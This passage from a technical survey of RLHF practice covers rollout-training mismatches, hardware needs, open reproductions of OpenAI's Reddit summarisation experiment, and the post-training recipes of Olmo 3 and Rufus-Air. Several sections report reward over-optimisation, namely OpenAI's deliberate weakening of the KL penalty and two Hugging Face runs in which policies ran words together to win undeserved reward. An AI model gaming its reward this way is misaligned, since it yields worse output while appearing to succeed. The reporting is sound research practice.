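Converting tokens to text and back can cause another fault. A policy might generate "unhappy" as "un" and "happy", while the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, produces "unh" and "appy" from the same word. Training would then adjust the probabilities of tokens that the policy never generated. The risk grows in long conversations where the policy uses tools, because the software may convert the entire history again at every turn.

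Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive to rounding differences. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can send the token to one during generation and the other during training. The update then changes weights that were not used to generate the token. DeepSeek reported that such switches destabilised its training.

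All of these faults can make a published result hard to repeat. A change in one early token may change the rest of the response, the reward and the next update. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) points out that each update also changes the responses that later updates learn from. Two groups with the same data and settings can therefore end up with different models if they use different GPUs or versions of vLLM.

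Libraries can also implement the same algorithm differently. Standard GRPO first averages over the tokens within each response, so each token in a five-token response has twice the influence of a token in a ten-token response. Other versions average over all the tokens in the batch, which gives every token equal influence. Lambert warns that the first method can push a model away from long answers and the second towards them. If a researcher finds that GRPO makes answers longer, the averaging method may be the cause. Errors such as training on the prompt as well as the response are just as hard to notice, because the run continues normally. The next section covers other errors involving padding, end-of-text tokens and dropout.

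### How the Rufus-Air team dealt with these faults

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Amazon, gives the most detailed open account of remedies. It describes the post-training of GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 106 billion parameters, of which it uses 12 billion for each token. The team adapted slime and kept Megatron and SGLang underneath.

They used Rollout Routing Replay for the routing problem. SGLang records which experts it used for each token, and Megatron uses the same ones in training. Hugging Face had written in March 2026 that none of the open libraries it surveyed could do this, but release notes from verl (2026) that same month list support for it with both vLLM and SGLang.

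To prevent tokens from changing, the team never rebuilds them from text. SGLang receives and returns token IDs, along with their probabilities, and the software passes these unchanged to training. This also prevents the software from silently rewriting earlier turns, or from training the policy on a tool call that another program has repaired. The software keeps a readable transcript only for inspection and evaluation.

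The team left some numerical differences in place. In the reasoning and coding stages, SGLang ran most of the model in 8-bit precision, while the updates used 16-bit. Replaying the routing removes only the mismatch caused by choosing different experts, so some rounding differences remained.

Chang and colleagues also found that large batches mattered for stability. Each step in their reasoning, coding and instruction-following stages used 4,096 to 8,192 responses, for example 16 responses to each of 256 prompts. They also tracked how many responses hit the length limit. In reasoning and coding, these responses did not count towards the update, so the policy learned from less of each batch as their number rose. When the number rose partway through the coding stage, they doubled the limit from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens.

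The team published the exact versions of its main software components, including the specific revisions of Megatron and SGLang, and a table of settings for each stage. Anyone repeating the work can therefore rule out many accidental differences. The effect of each remedy is less clear, since the team acknowledges that some of its conclusions rest on experience rather than controlled comparisons.

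### How much hardware a project needs

The table lists runs that Hu and colleagues, Havrilla and colleagues, and Chang and colleagues either completed or describe as possible.

| Training | Model size | Library | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7 billion | OpenRLHF | Four RTX 4090 consumer GPUs |
| ILQL with LoRA | 20 billion | trlX | 16 GPUs for 28 minutes |
| DPO | 34 billion | OpenRLHF | Eight A100s with 80 gigabytes each |
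| PPO | 70 billion | OpenRLHF | 16 A100s |
| RLHF stage of Rufus-Air | 106 billion | Adapted slime | 72 H200s |
| SFT stage of Rufus-Air | 106 billion | Adapted slime | 512 H200s for 13 days |

A student with one consumer GPU can learn the whole process on a small model. The introductory example for Hugging Face's TRL fine-tunes a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. Havrilla and colleagues found that combining LoRA with frozen layers made RLHF possible on a single consumer GPU even for medium-sized models. LoRA also greatly reduces the amount of data moved between programs, because the added matrices for a 7-billion-parameter model may take up only 50 megabytes, while the full weights take 14 gigabytes. In March 2026, however, slime did not support LoRA, and Open Instruct supported it for SFT and DPO but not for reinforcement learning.

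A university group with one eight-GPU machine can do serious research. Havrilla and colleagues trained models of up to 20 billion parameters comfortably on such a machine. With 16 A800 GPUs, OpenRLHF took about eight minutes to run PPO on 1,024 prompts with a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 80,000 prompts would take about ten hours, so a group could repeat an experiment several times in a week with different random seeds. With a 70-billion-parameter model, 80,000 prompts would take about four days on 32 A800s. Training on long reasoning responses would take much longer.

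A company training a large model through every stage needs far more. The SFT stage of Rufus-Air used about 160,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $480,000 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per H200. The reinforcement learning stages ran on 64 to 256 GPUs. Training the model to write and run software also required a separate service for up to about ten thousand isolated virtual machines, which cost around $10,000 a month to maintain.

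SFT was the largest expense the team could account for, but other researchers can avoid it by starting from a published SFT model. Even then, studying RLHF on a model as large as Rufus-Air would take dozens of H200s, so most university groups will have to work with smaller models and check whether their findings hold at larger sizes.

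## Reproducing OpenAI's summarisation results in the open

OpenAI's 2020 work on summarising Reddit posts is one of the few early RLHF results that outsiders can repeat almost from start to finish. The company released the posts and the human comparisons, and the models are small enough for a machine with eight GPUs. CarperAI and Hugging Face have each rebuilt the experiment and found that RLHF improved the summaries. Hugging Face also published its failed runs, which are at least as informative as the successful ones.

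### Why researchers use Reddit posts

Reddit users often add a summary of a sentence or two to long posts, headed "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). A public dataset contains about 3 million posts with these summaries. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI kept only posts from communities that a general reader could follow, with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. That left 123,169 posts for training and validation. Because the posters had written the summaries, the SFT stage needed no paid writers.

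The more common test at the time was a set of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, but a model can do well on those by copying. As in 2019, labellers preferred an article's first three sentences to the official summary. This time the researchers looked into why, and in a sample of 143 comparisons they found 20 where the copied sentences had won by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Of the 20 official summaries that lost, 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article. News sites had often written these summaries for readers who had already seen the headline. Copying does poorly on Reddit posts, so a model has to learn to compose a summary.

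Hugging Face's *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) adds practical reasons for reproducing the summarisation work rather than InstructGPT. Reproducing InstructGPT might mean judging 800 lines of generated code, and each training run takes a long time. A Reddit summary takes a few seconds to read, and its usual faults (gaps, mistakes and invented facts) are obvious to anyone who has read the post. The software limits posts to 512 tokens and summaries to about 50, so researchers can soon see the effect of changing a setting.

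Public human comparisons are harder to find than short texts. OpenAI's records list the model behind each summary, and some include the labeller's notes. The main drawback is that about two thirds of the posts are about relationships.

### OpenAI's experiment

To avoid the labelling problems of 2019, OpenAI trained labellers on comparisons the researchers had already made, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest labellers. Labellers first read the summaries without the post and wrote down their interpretation of each one, which exposed ambiguities that the post would have cleared up. On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so most of the remaining disagreement probably came from the difficulty of the task.

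OpenAI then trained models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, collecting new comparisons as the models improved. In the final test, labellers chose between a model's summary and the poster's own. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summary 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model trained only with SFT that was about ten times the size (12 billion parameters, according to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*).

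The 6.7-billion-parameter policy won about 70% of its comparisons. Labellers gave its summaries a perfect score for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the posters' summaries and 20% for an SFT model of the same size. The summaries improved most in how much of the important information they covered.

The policy also did well on news articles, although OpenAI had trained it only on Reddit posts. Labellers gave its news summaries an average of 5.25 out of 7. An SFT model of the same size scored 4.41 when trained on Reddit and 5.40 when trained on news summaries. The policy's summaries were shorter than the news-trained model's, at 175 characters against 300.

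OpenAI's tests of the reward models gave mixed results. When the researchers swapped the people in a summary, so that the wrong person did each thing, the larger model scored the original higher about 97% of the time. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice, the smaller model usually scored a summary higher if "What should I do?" was added at the end. This may be because most of the dataset consists of people asking for advice.

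The researchers also deliberately over-optimised some policies by weakening the KL penalty. As optimisation increased, labellers' ratings of the summaries rose and then fell, and eventually higher reward model scores corresponded to worse summaries. The two final policies had KL divergences of 18 and 14 from their SFT models.

Few groups could have repeated all of this, because reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days and the labelling took thousands of hours. Other groups can now use the released comparisons instead of repeating the labelling. However, OpenAI published only the 1.3-billion-parameter models, so nobody outside the company can test the policy that did best.

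### CarperAI's reproduction

CarperAI's version demonstrated its trlX library. Weights & Biases, which makes software for logging training runs, describes it in *Learning to Summarize using trlx* and a longer tutorial, *Implementing RLHF*. CarperAI started with GPT-J, an open base model with 6 billion parameters, and used PPO to train only eight of its layers.

CarperAI normalised the reward model's scores differently from OpenAI. OpenAI shifted all the scores by one constant so that the posters' own summaries averaged 0. CarperAI subtracted the score of the poster's summary from the score of each generated summary of the same post. If the reward model tends to score all of a post's summaries 3 points too high, CarperAI's method cancels that error, while OpenAI's leaves it in.

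The evidence in the tutorial is weak. The average reward rose during training, but PPO had used the validation posts as prompts, and CarperAI chose the final model by its average reward on the same posts. The other measure, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one, and it fell after PPO. OpenAI had seen a similar fall in a model that labellers preferred, and Weights & Biases takes the match as a good sign. But in OpenAI's tests, ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from SFT models and about 50% of the time, the level of chance, on summaries from an RLHF policy. A fall in ROUGE is therefore consistent with either a failed or a successful run.

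Havrilla and colleagues later ran a human evaluation of models trained with trlX. Annotators preferred the PPO model to an SFT model of the same size more than 70% of the time, at both 6 billion and 20 billion parameters. A chart in the paper includes OpenAI's result for reference, but OpenAI compared its policy with summaries written by people, while CarperAI compared its policy with the SFT model it started from. A model could win 70% of comparisons with a poor SFT model and still lose to most human-written summaries.

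CarperAI released the weights of its GPT-J policy as *openai_summarize_tldr_ppo*, so anyone willing to collect judgements could still run the missing comparison.

### Hugging Face's reproduction

The team at Hugging Face, led by Shengyi Huang, set out to reproduce OpenAI's results, including the finding that larger models did better at every stage. They used Pythia, EleutherAI's family of open base models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the SFT models on 116,722 posts and the reward models on 92,858 comparisons, going through each dataset once. (OpenAI reported 64,832 comparisons in its paper, and it isn't clear why the released training file has more.) During PPO, each policy generated a million summaries, about eight and a half passes through the posts. β was 0.05, as in OpenAI's main runs.

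OpenAI tried at least seven learning rates for each SFT and reward model. It also trained reward models with three to ten random seeds and kept the best. A seed fixes the random parts of a run, such as the order of the data. The Hugging Face team used one learning rate, 0.000003, for every stage and model size. They ran everything with four seeds and published all 36 resulting models with their training logs.

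| Pythia model | Reward model accuracy on Reddit summaries | Reward model accuracy on news summaries | Reward model's agreement with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 62.8% | 62.7% | About 40% |
| 2.8 billion | 66.9% | 66.5% | 72.6% |
| 6.9 billion | 68.9% | 68.6% | 76.7% |

OpenAI's labellers agreed only about 73% of the time, so an accuracy of 68.9% is close to the practical limit. The Reddit test was also harder than the training data because it compared summaries from 241 pairings of models or people, while the training set had 47. The reward models' accuracy barely dropped on news summaries, which none of them had trained on.

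The team was puzzled that the largest reward model was more accurate on pairs with a confidence of 1 (79.5%) than on pairs with a confidence of 9, the highest value (76.5%). Accuracy was lowest in the middle, at about 58% for a confidence of 6. OpenAI's description of the labelling may explain this. Labellers used a nine-point scale to record how sure they were that one summary was better than the other, "or the converse". If 1 means a strong preference for one summary and 9 a strong preference for the other, both ends mark easy pairs, and accuracy should be lowest near the middle. If so, anyone who has filtered "low-confidence" labels out of this dataset has removed some of the clearest ones.

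The final policies followed OpenAI's pattern, apart from some failures at the smallest size. The team had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, choose between each policy's summary and the poster's, and it chose the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summary nearly 80% of the time. The 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter policies also did better than OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter policy.

The team also trained DPO models on the same comparisons, in the same order and with the same learning rate. DPO was less accurate than an ordinary reward model at ranking the chosen summary above the rejected one, at all three sizes and with all four seeds.

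They suspect several causes. An ordinary reward model's loss is computed from its score at one token, while the DPO loss depends on every token in the summary. DPO's task may also be harder. A reward model can raise a score by 2 points with a small change to its last layer, but a DPO model's score is β times a change in log-probability, so at a β of 0.05 the log-probability has to rise by 40. For a typical summary of 32 tokens, that means making each token about 3.5 times as likely. The experiment measured how well DPO ranks existing summaries, not how well it writes new ones.

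### Details that the original paper left out

The team at Hugging Face did not have OpenAI's training code for this experiment, so they recovered some settings from the code that OpenAI did publish and inferred others from its released model. They describe 25 details, some of which are easy to get wrong when working from the paper alone. For example, the paper gives 1/(d + 1) for the reward model's initial weights, where d is the length of the list of numbers that the model computes at each token, but the code uses the square root of that value. Anyone who took the printed formula for a standard deviation would make these weights about 45 times too small in OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter model.

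Several of the most important details concern how a summary ends. Training software processes examples in batches and pads the shorter ones with tokens that it ignores when computing the loss. Many developers use the end-of-text token for padding, as the reward-model code in Weights & Biases' tutorial does. If they do this during supervised fine-tuning, the software also ignores the real end-of-text token, and the model never learns to stop. The Hugging Face team added a separate padding token, and their final models learned to end their summaries.

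The reward also has to be read at the end-of-text token. A reward model computes a number at every token, but its training adjusts only the one at the end-of-text token, so the rest are meaningless. For one summary by a 1-billion-parameter policy, the numbers started at −4.87 and were mostly negative until the end-of-text token, where the actual score was 0.65. Software that read the number from an earlier token would train the policy on noise without raising an error.

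A summary without an end-of-text token has no valid score. OpenAI's released policy always finished within 48 tokens, and the team suspects that OpenAI achieved this with a simple rule. Under this rule, the policy generates a fixed number of tokens, and the software discards everything after the first end-of-text token. If there isn't one, the summary gets a score of −1. Posters' summaries average 0, so the rule normally encourages the policy to finish. But if a policy were so poor that most of its finished summaries scored −3, it would score higher by never finishing.

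The team also turned off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a model during training. With dropout on, a token might have a probability of 10% when the policy generates it and 9% when PPO recomputes the probability, even though the weights haven't changed. The ratio between the two would then be 0.9 instead of 1. The same noise would affect the KL penalty.

The software shortens long posts by removing whole paragraphs from the end, so that the model doesn't have to summarise a text that breaks off mid-sentence. In one post, removing the last paragraph shortened the text from 519 tokens to 449.

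Reward whitening, which OpenAI's 2019 code included, rescales the rewards in each batch to a standard deviation of 1 without changing their average. The team trained policies with and without it and found that it did not help. Policies trained with whitening produced shorter summaries and had a lower win rate, but win rates differed little among summaries of similar length, so whitening seems to have affected length more than quality.

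Whitening is the only detail described here that the team tested in full PPO runs with and without it. The reasons for the others are convincing, and the complete recipe works, but the paper doesn't measure how much each of these details contributes.

### One post and its summaries

Hugging Face also published sample summaries with their scores. One of the summarised posts is from a 22-year-old who has been with a girlfriend for five years and has developed feelings for a friend. After two months of sadness and distance, the girlfriend insists on knowing what is wrong, and the poster tells her. They spend a week apart, but the feelings won't go away, and the poster asks what to do. The summaries in the table all come from 1-billion-parameter models, and the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model scored them.

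| Writer | What the summary contains | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Repetitive advice to the poster, with no ending | – | −6.72 |
| SFT model | Feelings for a friend that won't go away | 18 | −3.42 |
| The poster | A long relationship, love for someone else, the confession, the wish for it to stop | 19 | −1.66 |
| DPO model | New feelings, the girlfriend's questions, the wish for them to stop, a request for advice | 36 | 1.35 |
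| PPO model | Five years together, new feelings, being "completely lost", a request for advice | 31 | 2.87 |

The SFT summary is fluent but leaves out the girlfriend, and so the whole problem. The PPO and DPO summaries both fix this. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model gives the PPO summary an 82% chance of beating the DPO summary and a 99% chance of beating the poster's. A careful reader might doubt this with some reason, because the PPO summary omits the confession and its "I love her deeply" could refer to either woman. The poster's version is terse but covers everything important. The team found that the reward models' score gaps were not well calibrated, so the 99% is too precise in any case.

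The PPO model's summary of a second post contains a clearer mistake. The poster's mother turned up the television while exercising, and the poster took revenge by playing "Gangnam Style" loudly enough to shake the walls. The summary says the mother's noise shook the walls. The reward model gave it 1.33, almost the same as the 1.34 it gave the poster's accurate summary, although OpenAI's larger reward model had nearly always detected swapped roles in a test designed for the purpose.

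The team also checked how the base model ranked each token in the trained models' summaries, given the text before it. It ranked most of them first. The exceptions were mainly at the beginning, where the trained models start summarising instead of giving advice, and at the end, where they stop. This suggests that most of the ability to summarise was already in the base model.

### Why two of the smallest runs failed

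In two of the four PPO runs with 1-billion-parameter models, the policies began to run words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia", and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the posters' own less than 20% of the time. Yet their total reward, which PPO was maximising, was higher than in the other two runs, even after the KL penalty.

The penalty was too small to prevent this. The two policies reached divergences of about 50 and about 85, which gave penalties of 2.5 and 4.25 points at a β of 0.05. On ordinary summaries, the 1-billion-parameter reward model's scores had a standard deviation of about 1.7 and went as high as 8, so a policy that found a way to get undeserved points could easily gain more than it lost. OpenAI's final policies, with divergences of 18 and 14, had penalties of only 0.9 and 0.7 points at the same β.

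These divergences are very large for such short texts. Over 53 tokens, a divergence of 85 means each token is typically about five times as likely under the policy as under the SFT model. For OpenAI's smaller policy, the ratio is about 1.5.

Hugging Face does not explain why the reward model gave high scores to text without spaces. The model's training data probably contained no such text. The compared texts came from people and from models that wrote normally, so the reward model had no examples from which to learn that missing spaces are a fault. The smallest reward model was also unreliable in general. It agreed with GPT-3.5 only about 40% of the time, which is worse than chance, even though it agreed with the human labellers on 63% of pairs.

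One remedy would be to train small policies against a large reward model. Havrilla and colleagues used one reward model with 6 billion parameters to train policies from 440 million to 20 billion, and reported gains from PPO at most sizes. Their KL penalty was much weaker than Hugging Face's, but they trained only eight layers of each policy, which also limits how far a policy can move from its starting point. The gains may therefore not be due to the larger reward model.

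OpenAI's own 1.3-billion-parameter policy did not collapse, even though its learning rate was five times as high. This could be luck, or because OpenAI picked the best of several reward models while the Hugging Face team used all of theirs. Either way, a group that did only one run at this size would have been roughly as likely to conclude that the method fails as that it works.

### How far to trust the result

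Length is the most obvious alternative explanation for the high win rates. RLHF made the summaries longer in both experiments, and a longer summary can include more of the post. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, adjusting for length lowered the larger policy's win rate by about 5 points, to around 65%. Length also accounted for about a third of that policy's lead over the SFT model.

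Length matters, but it doesn't explain the whole improvement over SFT. The team at Hugging Face grouped summaries by their length relative to the poster's and found that PPO beat SFT in every group. PPO's win rate rose with length, which could mean that GPT-3.5 is biased towards long summaries or that longer ones are better. Havrilla and colleagues also trained models with ILQL, which needs no fresh responses. These models wrote shorter summaries than the SFT models, but annotators often preferred them because they covered the key points better.

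The choice of judge is a bigger concern. The Hugging Face team randomised the order of the summaries, which addresses one known bias of AI judges. They report how often GPT-3.5 agreed with their reward models, but not how often it agreed with OpenAI's labellers, although they could have checked this with the released comparisons. The 80% win rate from GPT-3.5 is therefore no evidence that the open model is better than OpenAI's, which won about 70% of comparisons judged by people. The comparison with OpenAI's released policy is fairer because GPT-3.5 judged both sides, and it shows that a larger open model can beat a smaller OpenAI one. A test at equal size would need OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter policy, which was not released.

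The result is strong evidence that OpenAI's method works outside OpenAI, and that its benefits grow with model size from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. It is weaker evidence about current models, because the Pythia models date from 2023 and 53-token summaries avoid most of the problems that long responses cause, such as outdated policies and runs held up by the slowest response. The task takes little compute, so it is a useful first test for a new algorithm, but developers would still need to try the algorithm on longer and more varied tasks.

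The recipe is still used as a starting point. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for PPO in the TRL library, lists the reproduction among its references. Its sample command starts from the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, with the same learning rate and a penalty of 1 for a missing end-of-text token, but uses data on descriptive writing instead of Reddit posts. The command is only meant to check that the software runs. Anyone who then trains a model of that size in earnest should read some of its output as the reward rises, since Hugging Face's two failed runs would have looked like its best if judged by reward alone.

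## Complete open recipes and the place of RLHF in them

In OpenAI's summarisation experiment, RLHF was the last of three stages and the purpose of the project. Open recipes for general-purpose models now have as many as eight stages. Their reinforcement learning mostly rewards answers that a program can check, and preference training is a single stage that comes before or after it.

Open recipes gained training stages gradually. Hugging Face trained Zephyr (2023) from the base model Mistral 7B with SFT and then DPO, and Tülu 2 used the same two stages on Llama 2. Tülu 3 (2024) added RLVR after DPO. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) accordingly lists public checkpoints for two trained stages of Zephyr and Tülu 2 and three of Tülu 3. Researchers who want to study preference training without RLVR can use Tülu 3's DPO checkpoint, as *Coopshift* (2026) does. Tülu 3's developers also documented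 their work in unusual detail, and Chang and colleagues, the Amazon team behind Rufus-Air, name it as an exception to the thin reporting of most post-training recipes.

### Olmo 3 and the Dolci data

The Allen Institute for AI used the same three stages for Olmo 3, but trained the base models itself and released their training data too. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two main lines of post-training, each at 7 and 32 billion parameters. Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before answering, and Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. The post-training data for both is called Dolci.

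The SFT data for Think has about 2.27 million examples. The prompts come mostly from public collections, including 83,000 from WildChat and 6,800 from OpenAssistant. The largest group is 753,000 mathematics examples, many of which repeat a problem with a different solution. Other open models generated the responses. Alibaba's QwQ-32B generated most of the mathematics and code, and DeepSeek R1 generated the chat and safety responses. The team then removed unfinished reasoning, code that failed its tests, and responses that broke a checkable instruction.

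The DPO data has 200,000 pairs for Think and about 260,000 for Instruct. UltraFeedback contributes 32,778 of Think's prompts, but new models wrote the responses, so the data doesn't use GPT-4's original scores.

The last stage uses about 105,000 prompts for Think. Programs check mathematics, code, and whether a response obeys instructions such as a word limit. About a fifth of the prompts are general chat, and for these Qwen 3 32B scores each response from 0 to 1, sometimes comparing it with a reference answer. This scoring is the part of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning closest to RLHF, though it involves no trained reward model and no human comparisons.

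The chat prompts seem worth including. When the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on checkable instructions, its score on IFEval, a test of such instructions, rose while its score on AlpacaEval, a test of chat, fell. Training on the full mixture kept both high. Ettinger and colleagues think the judge's scores kept the model writing well-formed replies.

The algorithm is a version of GRPO that drops the KL penalty and the division by the standard deviation, and gives every token in the batch equal weight. Removing the penalty did not destabilise training.

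The Allen Institute released the weights after each stage, the data for each stage, the training and evaluation code, and training logs. A researcher can take the SFT checkpoint, change only the DPO data and compare the result with the official model. Starting from that checkpoint also saves most of the training time, because post-training took only about 9 of the 56 days that the team spent on the first 32-billion-parameter Think model. The institute also released Olmo 3 RL-Zero, a set of 7-billion-parameter models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

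The stages are sometimes less separate than their names suggest. Instruct's SFT began from Think's SFT checkpoint, and starting there raised the average score of an intermediate version from 44.5 to 47.8. Comparing Instruct's SFT checkpoint with the base model therefore measures the effect of two rounds of SFT, the first of which taught the model to reason at length.

### What each stage added

The table gives scores for the 32-billion-parameter models. AIME is an American mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and IFBench tests whether models follow checkable instructions of kinds absent from their training. Olmo 3.1 Think is the same model after about three times as many steps of reinforcement learning.

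| Test | Think, SFT | Think, DPO | Think, RLVR | 3.1 Think | 3.1 Instruct, SFT | 3.1 Instruct, DPO | 3.1 Instruct, RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
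| AlpacaEval | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO improved mathematics and coding as well as chat, as Ettinger and colleagues on the Olmo team had intended. They used it to improve skills where SFT no longer helped. Earlier open projects mostly treated preference training as a way to match human tastes, and left it out when they built reasoning models.

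RLVR helped most with instructions that a program can check, and with Instruct's mathematics. It also reversed some of DPO's gains in chat. Think's AlpacaEval score rose by 9.5 points with DPO, then lost the whole gain by the end of the longer run. Instruct gained 27.5 points and then lost about 10 of them. AlpacaEval scores vary by only about 1.2 points between runs, so these losses are unlikely to be due to chance. The judge's scores on chat prompts evidently did not prevent the loss at this size, whatever their effect on the smaller model. An AI judge also scores AlpacaEval, so the drop may partly reflect a change in style rather than worse answers.

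The team also ran a more direct comparison on the 7-billion-parameter Think model, using the average of ten tests.

| Stages | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT and RLVR | 71.9 |
| SFT, DPO and RLVR | 74.1 |

DPO added 2.6 points on its own and 2.2 when RLVR followed, which suggests that RLVR does not make DPO redundant. These scores come from a single run of each test, and none of the ten tests measures chat, so they support DPO as preparation for reasoning but don't show how much it helps with anything else.

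### How delta learning labels pairs without a judge

The Allen Institute's earlier recipes, including Tülu 3, had an AI judge compare responses from a varied pool of models, much as UltraFeedback did. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the team first tried updating this method by using GPT-4.1 as the judge and newer models to write the responses. The resulting model averaged 55.4 on nine tests, compared with 55.5 for one trained on the preference data from OLMo 2, the previous generation. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the new responses were all too good, so the chosen and rejected ones hardly differed. Adding weaker models to the pool and always using the worst response as the rejected one raised the average to 57.4.

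Delta learning, which Ettinger and colleagues take from Geng and colleagues (2025), does not use a human or AI judge to compare responses. In the Qwen 3 pairs mentioned earlier, the chosen response always comes from the 32-billion-parameter model, on the assumption that it usually answers better than the 0.6-billion-parameter model.

The method works because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between how much training has changed the log-probabilities of the two responses. Suppose both Qwen models begin by restating the question, but only the larger one checks its result at the end. Training then has little effect on how often the policy restates the question, since both responses do it. The policy does learn to check its results more often, because only the chosen responses include a check. According to the theory, the policy can therefore learn from a chosen response that is no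 better than what it already writes.

Ettinger and colleagues tested this on an early 7-billion-parameter version of Think that averaged 70.3 on ten tests. Further SFT on the chosen responses alone lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the same responses, paired with weaker, rejected ones, raised it to 72.9. The team attributes the drop to the chosen responses being worse than the examples the model had already learned from. This is only a conjecture, and a little surprising, since Qwen 3 32B itself averages 83.2 on these tests. The comparison does show that the rejected responses contributed something the chosen ones could not provide alone.

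The improvement was uneven in a way that fits the theory. The two Qwen models differ most in mathematics and coding, by 55 to 76 points, and the policy gained between 3 and 8 points on each of those tests. They differ least on IFEval, by 25 points, and the policy's score on that test fell by 4.5 points. Delta learning also lowered the IFEval score in a separate experiment with Instruct, by 4.6 points.

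Combining the two kinds of data worked best for Instruct. Delta learning alone averaged 57.6, about the same as the improved judge's data, and the combination averaged 60.4. More than two thirds of that gain came from a single test, BigBenchHard, which rose from 49.5 to 66.9. But adding judged pairs also brought the IFEval score almost back to where it had started, which suggests that the model learns different things from the two sources.

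Larger models also tend to write longer responses, so delta learning can teach a policy to be long-winded. For Instruct's chat data, the team kept only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This lowered some mathematics scores after DPO, but the more concise model did better after reinforcement learning. At 7 billion parameters, this was probably because responses were limited to about 8,000 tokens during reinforcement learning, and a concise model could fit more useful reasoning within that limit.

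Scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles stopped improving after about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while AIME scores were still rising at that point. The team therefore treated dataset size as a setting to tune.

### The October 2026 test of its limits

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, got a much less favourable result. They started with the preference dataset for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, in which an AI judge had ranked responses from many models. They kept the prompts but replaced all the responses with new ones from a larger and a smaller model in the same family. They did this with several pairs of models, including the Qwen 3 pair that was used for Olmo 3.

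On average across four tests, the original data improved OLMo 2 by 4.80 points, while the single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.14. The difference was greatest on IFEval, where the original data added 7.79 points and the single pairs lowered the score by 0.31. The researchers also trained six other models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on pairs from Qwen 3 4B and 0.6B. Three got worse, and the others stayed about the same or improved much less than with the original data.

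Curci and colleagues think the policy learns to recognise which model wrote a response. If one model always writes the chosen response, any habit of that model predicts the label, however irrelevant it is to quality. Let p₁ be the share of the larger model's responses that have some feature, such as bullet points, and p₂ the share of the smaller model's. Someone who looked only at that feature could pick out the chosen response with an accuracy of

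½ + ½ |p₁ − p₂|

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, choosing the response with bullet points, and guessing at random when both or neither have them, picks the larger model's response 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help, because the new pairs have the same bias. When the responses come from many models and a judge chooses between them, a model that often uses bullet points sometimes writes the rejected response, so bullet points predict the preferred response less accurately.

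The measurements fit this account. For the Qwen 3 pair used in Olmo 3, the chosen response was longer in 81% of cases, compared with 55% in the original dataset. Length can't be the whole problem, since pairs from the OLMo 2 family had no such bias and still gave poor results. Formatting also differed. A simple classifier using only features such as bold text and headings separated the chosen and rejected answers to school mathematics problems well for one pair of models and almost perfectly for another. During training, policies also learned to rank single-pair data far more accurately than the original data, without a matching improvement on the tests.

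The evidence for the mechanism is indirect because the researchers did not remove the stylistic differences and train again. They also drew responses from nine models instead of two, still without a judge. This improved the average for three of the four models they trained, but all four remained well below the results with judged data.

It isn't clear why delta learning worked so much better for Olmo 3. The Olmo team started from stronger SFT models, chose its prompts by experiment and, for Instruct, limited the difference in length between paired responses. Curci and colleagues changed only the responses in a dataset that other people had designed for a different method. Both teams tuned the learning rate, so careless training is an unlikely explanation. Their results differ mainly on mathematics, and both teams found single-pair data poor at teaching a model to follow instructions. A developer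 with access to a judge has good reason to use both kinds of data, as the Olmo team did for Instruct. For Think, the team used delta learning alone and relied on RLVR to repair the damage to instruction following.

### Rufus-Air's eight stages

The recipe for Amazon's Rufus-Air, from September 2026, uses preference training for a different purpose. Chang and colleagues start with SFT on 9 million examples from 17 public datasets, with no new human annotation. After SFT alone, the model scored higher than GLM-4.5-Air, the base model developer's own finished version, on IFEval, IFBench and two years of AIME. Six stages of reinforcement learning follow, the last of which is RLHF. The table gives one target test for each stage after SFT.

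| Stage | Source of the reward | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Programs that check answers | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 68.2 | 73.5 |
| Coding | Tests run on the code | LiveCodeBench | 68.6 | 75.9 |
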